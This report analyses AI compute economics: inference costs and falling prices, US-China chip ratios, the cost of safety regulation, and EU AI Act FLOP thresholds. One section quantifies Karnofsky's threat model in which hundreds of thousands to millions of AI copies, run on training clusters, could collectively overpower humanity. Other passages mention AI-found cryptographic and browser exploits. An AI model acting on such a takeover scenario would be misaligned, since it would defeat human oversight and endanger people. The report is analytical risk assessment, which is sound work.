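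A more general problem is that most of the data compares different models. A model that uses many tokens may simply be inefficient, so a flat average at high token counts doesn't prove that a particular model would gain nothing from a larger budget. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that public results are sparse and come mostly from science and mathematics, and that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. His analysis leaves out repeated attempts, which are often the easiest way to use more compute on a hard problem.

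Inference can also improve later models. A developer can have a model think for a long time about many problems, keep the best solutions and train a new model to produce them directly. Ord has suggested that repeating this could raise capability quickly without larger pretraining runs. Ruiloba Portilla found that the preconditions already exist, namely small models and cheap inference, but public data can't show whether developers are running such a loop or how well it works.

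### A $100,000 attack

Finding a single cryptographic attack can take far more inference than a standard evaluation allows. HAWK, which nobody had yet deployed, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

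In the $50,000 evaluation above, each attempt costs $10. The work on HAWK cost 10,000 times as much, so if "find a weakness in HAWK" had been one of the 500 tasks, all ten attempts would almost certainly have failed. The team's whole budget would have paid for only 30 hours of the work, assuming a constant rate of spending. Anthropic's figures don't show when the decisive idea came or how much the researcher's guidance contributed, so a cheaper attempt might have succeeded, but someone still had to be willing to keep paying long after an ordinary test would have stopped.

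Other dangerous tasks cost less but would still exceed a $10 limit. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. $1,000 is very little for a flaw in a browser with over 200 million users. An evaluator could compare such a cost with what an attacker would gain and set each task's limit accordingly.

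### Falling prices

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to cryptographic research, an attack that cost $100,000 in July 2026 would cost about $7,700 a year later and $600 a year after that. Nobody has measured the rate for open-ended research, though, and it may be slower.

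The best-known price decline was steeper than the average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold decline, as Tabarrok (2026) pointed out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

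Estimates of the average also depend on the method. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price per token by the tokens it needed to complete a broad set of tests, and found that this cost fell by a median of 73-fold a year. When he weighted the trends by their statistical precision, the estimate rose to 32,000-fold, mostly because o1 had been so expensive. Without the group of models that included o1, the weighted estimate was 27-fold.

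All these rates describe the cost of matching an earlier result. A team testing the newest model pays its current price, and the model may use more tokens than its predecessor. The decline in cost matters more for judging how long a dangerous ability will remain expensive. If costs fell 13-fold a year, in about three and a half years a result that costs $100,000 today would cost $10, the price of one attempt in the example evaluation.

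### How many copies a training cluster can run

A well-known argument about AI risk also relies on inference arithmetic. In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only human-level abilities could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together against it. He expected there to be enough because training a model takes far more compute than running it, and the chips used for training can run copies once training ends. He assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP around 2036 and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each copy. The same compute could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

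With numbers closer to those of recent models, a training run uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 10⁷ seconds (about four months), so the cluster delivers 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the model needs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the same cluster can generate 4.2 million tokens a second, enough to run about 424,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Running around the clock, these copies would work as many hours a week as 1.8 million full-time employees.

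The FLOP per token figure is based on 1.5 operations per parameter and a somewhat longer training run than Chinchilla's rule implies. Under the standard formulas, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces a 500-billion-parameter model that needs 10¹² FLOP per token, which reduces the number of streams to 300,000.

The assumption about training data matters more. Training takes 6ND FLOP over T seconds, so the cluster's speed is 6ND/T. Dividing by the 2N FLOP needed for each token gives:

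tokens per second ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

Model size cancels out of the calculation. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days, so its cluster could in principle have produced 9.5 million tokens a second. That is enough for 950,000 streams of 10 tokens a second each, even though the run used only a ninth as much compute as the one above. Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes Karnofsky's argument stronger than it was in 2022.

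Memory makes it weaker, because each stream needs room for its KV cache. If the cluster in the example used H100s at 40% utilisation, it would need about 7,600 of them, or 950 servers with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 471 gigabytes on each server, leaving 169 for KV caches. Each server handles about 450 of the 424,000 streams, so each stream gets about 380 megabytes. Even with Kimi K2.6's compact cache, that holds only about 11,000 tokens, which is enough for a conversation but not for an agent working on a long project.

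If every stream needs a context of 128,000 tokens, a server can hold 37 streams and the cluster about 35,000. These streams wouldn't run fast enough to make up for there being fewer of them. At the 30% bandwidth efficiency that Epoch measured, the chips can read their whole memory about 12 times a second, so each stream would generate about 12 tokens a second, or perhaps three times that if the system predicts several tokens ahead.

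| Change to the original estimate | Streams |
|---|---|
| None | 424,000 |
| Standard formulas for training and inference | 300,000 |
| 35 tokens a second for each stream, about the minimum users accept | 121,000 |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens on H100 servers | 35,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3's actual run | 950,000 |

Newer clusters have much more memory. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would fill about 1,400 racks, each with 13.4 terabytes of memory. If the model's parameters took up 2 terabytes of every rack, the cluster would have room for about 3.5 million streams with contexts of 128,000 tokens. This fits Amodei's prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances of a powerful model by about 2027. But 3.5 million streams are too few for Cotra and Piper's bolder claim in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*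 that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. A lab with 1,000 employees would need 24 million streams running day and night to do that.

The supply of fast memory also limits AI chip production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses this limit to estimate the number of agents worldwide. It projects memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, works out how many GPUs these would supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each GPU can run. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a cheaper model. The population that Karnofsky expected from one developer's training run could therefore exist within a few years, but with today's best models it would take most of the world's new chips.

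### Who gets the tokens

Customers already want much of this capacity. Epoch estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could generate 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6 on short requests, but only 500 million on 128,000-token requests. It also estimated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Long requests from programmers alone could therefore exhaust the supply.

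Demand also appeared to be growing faster than capacity. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the number of tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. Anthropic was already lowering usage limits at busy times. The demand figure is rough, because it mixes small and large models and counts cheap, repeated input together with new output. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) later gave a higher capacity figure for agents alone, but it is still well below tenfold. Capacity for agents has outpaced raw computing capacity because running them depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore includes both in a new index.

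Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, that companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for. They calculated that just a fifth of the projected hardware, serving paying customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. But extrapolating leading developers' recent revenue growth gives about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Both of Epoch's analyses could be right if people want far more tokens than they get now, but only at lower prices.

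Customer demand is a weaker limit on Karnofsky's argument than memory is. A developer with paying customers would lose revenue by turning a whole cluster over to copies of its own model, but it could do so if it valued the copies' work more than that revenue. It also has more chips than it used for training. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 15% of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

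Some of this capacity already goes to AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value, at customer prices, of the tokens used by OpenAI researchers' coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while OpenAI's total computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year.

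## The cost of safety rules and the compute gap between the United States and China

Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States often argue that such laws would help China overtake American developers. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports safety rules, estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, and so reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8-fold. One of his inputs, the cost of training GPT-6, was probably at least five times too high.

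### The estimate, step by step

Alexander was referring to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest developers to disclose a safety policy, not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. The cost of testing is the easiest to estimate. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do such tests, and Alexander put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million respectively. Companies pay higher salaries, so he estimated $25 million for a developer to do the same work itself.

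He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train. Testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure and 0.03% to the higher one, and he used 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He then added "maybe another 1%" for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He said he didn't know their details, so the second 1% is a guess. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys 1/1.02 as much training, and 10 ÷ 1.02 is 9.8.

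### What GPT-6 cost to train

OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price assumed for such chips in the section on inference, running 100,000 of them would cost about $860 million for three months or about $1.75 billion for six. Alexander's range is 14 to 87 times higher.

Past trends suggest a somewhat larger sum. GPT-4.5's training run cost about $390 million in mid-2024, and training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, so a run in mid-2026 would cost $4.8 billion. At that pace, the cost of a run would not reach $25 billion until late 2027, or $75 billion until the second half of 2028.

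OpenAI's budget supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It committed about $50 billion for 2026, so a $75 billion run would have cost more than its entire compute budget for the year, which also covers serving users. If half of the $50 billion goes to R&D, as in 2025, a $25 billion run would leave nothing for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. At 10% of $25 billion, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would cost $2.5 billion in total.

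Alexander's range of $25–75 billion is closer to what companies pay to build data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so that range would pay for 0.7 to 2 gigawatts. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, which is in the middle of Alexander's range. But only part of a data centre's price should count towards the cost of one run, and even the whole of Astra's cluster would have cost much less than Alexander's figure. Each GPU, with its share of the other equipment, draws about 2.1 kilowatts, so 100,000 GPUs need 0.21 gigawatts, and a data centre of that size costs about $8 billion. The most likely explanation is that Alexander confused the cost of a run with the cost of a building programme, but this is uncertain because he doesn't break his figure down.

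### The share recalculated

For a $25 billion run, Alexander's percentages come to $25 million for testing, $250 million including delay and complexity, and $500 million with future rules. The table compares these same sums with different baselines.

| Compared with | Testing alone | With delay and complexity | With future rules | A tenfold lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $500 million run | 5% | 50% | 100% | 5.0 |
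| A $1 billion run | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 6.7 |
| A $25 billion run | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 9.7 |
| OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% | 9.9 |

The cost of safety rules should be compared with a developer's yearly compute spending. The top row compares it with a single run, which makes the rules appear to halve the American lead. But the tenfold lead is a ratio of all the compute in each country, and a developer pays for testing out of its whole budget. The $25 million is also a yearly cost, since Alexander derived it from annual budgets. The rules cost 1–3% of a year's compute spending, which is about what he said. His answer was reasonable because his figure for one run happens to be close to what OpenAI probably spends on R&D compute in a year.

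The $250 million is less certain than it looks in the table. Alexander's contacts gave their answer as a share of training costs, and 1% of a run that actually costs $1 billion is $10 million, which is less than the testing itself costs. They may have had a much smaller sum than $250 million in mind. Developers also already do much of this testing, so a law adds only the cost of the tests they would otherwise skip.

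Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, so a $25 million testing programme would equal 18% of MiniMax's compute budget and 12% of Z.ai's. The bills Alexander describes avoid this problem by covering only the biggest companies.

Those companies also lose little time. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so losing 2% of it sets a developer back four or five days. At that rate, a rule that held up a developer's work for a month would set it back as much as losing an eighth of its compute. Delay could therefore matter far more than the price of the tests.

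### Whether friction is a percentage

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected the conclusion. He argued in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that hiring evaluators slows the whole organisation because it requires extra coordination. His example was Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees. He thought it held the business back by far more than its 2.5% share of staff. He granted that the harm it prevents may justify the slowdown.

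Alexander replied in the comments that his 1% already included this friction, since he had multiplied the cost of testing by ten. Raising the figure again would count the friction twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but said that Alexander was treating friction as a tax when it was "a structural limit on velocity".

In a hypothetical example, a developer that loses 2% of its compute to safety rules falls four or five days behind and stays that far behind. If new procedures instead add a week to every six-month development cycle, the developer falls further behind with each cycle. After three years it is nearly six weeks behind, and the delay has reduced a tenfold lead in compute to the equivalent of about an 8.4-fold lead.

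Alexander is right about the double counting, provided his contacts were thinking of the whole organisation's speed and not just the safety team's. Neither man had measurements, since Alexander based his multiplier on informal conversations and Krishnan never estimated how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. It would be better to compare how long developers take to release models before and after a law comes into force. Krishnan also pointed out that the major developers already spend heavily on evaluations and monitoring. This weakens his own objection, because a law that requires what developers already do slows them less than one that requires something new.

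Alexander gave his own example of a law whose burden can't be measured in compute. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He feared that small organisations would respond by not using AI. That could hurt the United States in a competition to put AI to use, even if American companies trained the same models.

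### Checking the tenfold lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter export controls, published the scenarios that Alexander used. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the United States already had five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. Its higher ratios are for chips added during 2026, and Alexander's tenfold figure looks more like one of those than a ratio of existing capacity.

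IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship chip, in 2026. American customers would get three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million. Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000, so American customers would get 31 times as many. If Chinese buyers smuggled 4% of American production, they would gain another 276,000, and the ratio would fall to 11.7. Smuggling a small share of American chips has a large effect on the ratio because China makes so few of its own.

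Smuggling on that scale would shrink the lead as much as 49 compounded 2% costs. Legal exports could shrink it further. At the time, the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. IFP's export scenarios range from a fourfold American lead to a 1.1-fold Chinese lead, though the scenario with a Chinese lead assumes that other American companies also sell their chips to China. Alexander's claim that export policy matters far more than safety rules is therefore well supported, even if IFP's figures are off by a factor of two or three.

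The US government decided against exporting the B30A but then allowed exports of the older H200. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that unlimited H200 sales would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much new compute as China. Without exports or smuggling, the ratio would be 21 if developers used 8-bit arithmetic and 49 if they used the newest chips' faster 4-bit format. TIME reported that export rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, equal to about 235,000 B300s by IFP's conversion. Adding these to the smuggling scenario lowers the ratio to 7.6.

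Newer counts of existing chips also give a US-to-China ratio below ten. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies made about 0.9 million of these, bought 0.46 million legally from abroad and smuggled in 0.45 million. They rented the remaining million, approximately, in foreign data centres, mainly in Southeast Asia.

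Whether to count the rented chips as China's depends on the question. Chinese companies can train models on them, but foreign governments could cut off access. If 72% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide are in the United States, it has about five times as much compute as China when the rented chips are included in China's total, and about eight times as much when they are not.

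| What the ratio compares | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| Chips added in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 |
| Chips added in 2026, with smuggling | 11–12 |
| Chips added in 2026, with smuggling and 890,000 H200s | 7.6 |
| Chips added in 2026, with exports of the B30A and similar chips | 4.0 to 0.9 |
| Chips located in each country, Epoch AI | 7 |
| Chips in the US against all those Chinese companies can use | 5 |

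The estimate of smuggled chips is one of the weakest inputs. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, nearly 50% above ChinaTalk's figure. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on the compute that Chinese models need, also arrived at about 2.8 million, which gives some support to the overall total.

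A five- to eightfold lead hardly changes the result for safety rules, since a 2% cost would reduce a sixfold lead to about 5.9-fold. But it means the United States is less far ahead than Alexander thought. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold lead equals about 17 months, while a fivefold lead equals 12 months.

### Who owns and uses the chips

A national total doesn't show how much compute any one developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is therefore a poor guide to which developers can train the largest models. Its figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

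Epoch AI has separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
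| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its data-centre capacity year by year, and it reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch worked out which Nvidia chips OpenAI had probably added each year and how much power each one draws. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million, within 6% of the first result.

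The same two kinds of evidence, capacity and spending, give different results for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. OpenAI's estimate could also be wrong.

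The five medians add up to 6.1 million. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the time, since new chips take months to install, so these developers used a little under 40% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, image and video generation, and social media recommendation systems as likely users of the rest. Rules that applied to all five developers would therefore not cover most AI chips, though few of the uncovered chips would be training the most capable models.

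These shares are changing quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That deal alone moved about half of SpaceXAI's end-of-2025 compute to a competitor, so the table's ranking is already out of date.

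Epoch AI considered a scenario in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its investment each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

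### From compute to judgments about actors

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about 60% as much compute as ChinaTalk attributes to all of China, where many companies share the supply. A Chinese developer would need an unusually large share of the country's chips to match the largest American training runs. A safety researcher who wants to know where the biggest models will come from over the next year or two can reasonably focus on a few American companies.

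China's smaller supply of compute doesn't necessarily mean its models are far behind. Fortune (2026) reported results from Stanford's AI Index, which compared models on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 but by only 39 in March 2026. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by "several months or more" and that American models clearly led on tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put American compute at five times China's but still expected China to be only three to six months behind.

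Compute alone would suggest a gap of a year or more. The actual gap is smaller partly because neither country puts all its chips into one model. Chinese developers also need fewer experiments because they learn from American developers, whose research they can read and whose models' output they can train on. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude.

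For someone worried about misuse, the delay before anyone can download a comparable model matters more than the national gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, defenders should expect to face that skill without the developer's safeguards by about August. The delay may differ for other skills, such as biology, so researchers would need to measure it separately. Z.ai's budget would have been a poor guide to the cybersecurity delay, because OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025, which at fivefold annual growth would put Z.ai almost two years behind.

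Revenue shows which companies can pay for their chips out of sales. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Those two companies' annualised revenue had reached $105 billion by August 2026, so the six Chinese companies may earn around $10 billion a year. But Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year, as Chan noted. Its other businesses can pay for that, so low AI revenue doesn't prove a Chinese developer will run out of money for compute.

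We can't tell from any of these figures what a government or company intends to do with its chips. Alexander believed that China's leaders didn't expect superintelligence and planned to stay a year or two behind on models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. As evidence, he cited rumours that Beijing was making its AI companies use Chinese chips even when better foreign ones were available. Krishnan drew the opposite conclusion from the same policy, that the government was willing to accept weaker models now so that it could have its own chip industry later. He also noted that the heads of some Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, believe in superintelligence.

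## The EU AI Act: a legal threshold measured in FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have to manage the most serious risks. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. A developer near that threshold has to estimate its own compute, and the estimate can depend more on which computation it must count than on the arithmetic.

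### What crossing the line triggers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose.

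A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total FLOP before the main pretraining run begins. In the notification, the developer gives the FLOP to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number.

The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The law reserves the systemic-risk category for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the natural argument is that the model is well behind them. Test results and forecasts from scaling laws can support this. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt. It has to prove its case and meet all the obligations while it waits for a decision. The Commission can also designate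 a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage is the larger amount once turnover passes €500 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

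### What a developer must count

A developer can estimate compute by counting operations with the 6ND formula, by multiplying the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, or by any other method it believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a model estimated at 7.7 × 10²⁴ or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could actually have used 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V3, leaving out attention changes the total by 13%, which the Commission would tolerate. An estimate from chips and time that assumes 40% of the 8-bit peak speed would fall outside the margin, because it gives 2.3 times the operation count.

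The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
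| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Training a larger model whose output the new model learns from | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that a former US executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations was less clear about fine-tuning. The Commission doesn't mention training steps that a developer throws away when it rewinds a run after a crash. Calculating operations from the number of tokens the finished model was trained on leaves those steps out,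 while calculating them from chip-hours includes them unless the developer subtracts them.

Two models from earlier sections are close enough to the threshold for such details to matter. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold. That figure leaves out attention and all reinforcement learning, so the total is very probably above 10²⁵.

Reflection AI's Beam is harder to classify. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reinforcement learning used about 2.2 times as many chip-days. If the chips had done useful arithmetic at the same rate in both stages, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the threshold. But most of the reinforcement learning chips were generating attempts, which usually means lower utilisation, so the true total is probably below the threshold. Counting only the chips that updated the model would give a total of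 about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Its new duties are mostly limited to what it changed, but if the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold.

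Reasoning training has shown that a small amount of extra compute can make a large difference to a model, contrary to the assumption behind the rule. Epoch AI points out that R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 with reinforcement learning, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest over 8,000 training steps. Epoch estimated the extra compute at about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, while DeepSeek's later figures imply only about 4% of the chip time. On either estimate, an outside company that made the same change wouldn't have become the provider.

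### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The threshold appears to have stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP after the EU amended the AI Act. The amendments began to apply on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The main changes listed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* are later deadlines for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the Commission's own document and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) both give 18 July 2025.

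The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

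### A worked estimate

Few developers publish the kind of calculation the Commission asks for. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) published one in *Thomson* for Thomson-1.0-Large, a model from the information company Thomson Reuters. They started with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 17 billion active parameters, and trained it further on Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip has a peak 16-bit throughput of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

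| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Other models scoring the answers | 32 | 201 | 35–56% | 2.6 × 10²² |
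| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

For the first row, the calculation is 128 chips × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.85. The weakest input is utilisation, which the team measured while training a smaller model and applied to the large one. The measurements for reinforcement learning varied by ±16.5 percentage points in the first stage and ±19.3 in the second. The 85% for continued pretraining is far above the usual 30–50%, so it may describe how much of the time the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did.

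A flat 30% would give 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the team's figure is about 2.2 times higher. Chen and colleagues give the formula for checking the total by counting operations, but not the result. If the 85% is right, the model would have processed up to 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 days of continued pretraining, so anyone who knew the token count could test that percentage.

None of this affects the legal conclusion. At 100% utilisation the total would be 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of the threshold. Even if the team had done all the arithmetic in 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed, the maximum would be about 14%.

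The estimate leaves out the compute used to train Qwen3.5 originally. The Commission says developers should count the compute used to produce any existing weights they build into a model, and this arguably applies here. But Qwen3.5's developer, Alibaba, would have needed to train it on about 94 trillion tokens for the combined total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

Thomson Reuters also has to consider the one-third rule, under which a company's legal position can depend on what it can find out about someone else's training run. Its 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP is a third of the compute needed to train Qwen3.5 on 13.5 trillion tokens, which is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Alibaba used more tokens than that, Thomson Reuters doesn't become the provider under this rule. If nobody could estimate Qwen3.5's training compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure for modifying an ordinary model, and Thomson Reuters would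 exceed it 14-fold.

### Distillation and other disputed items

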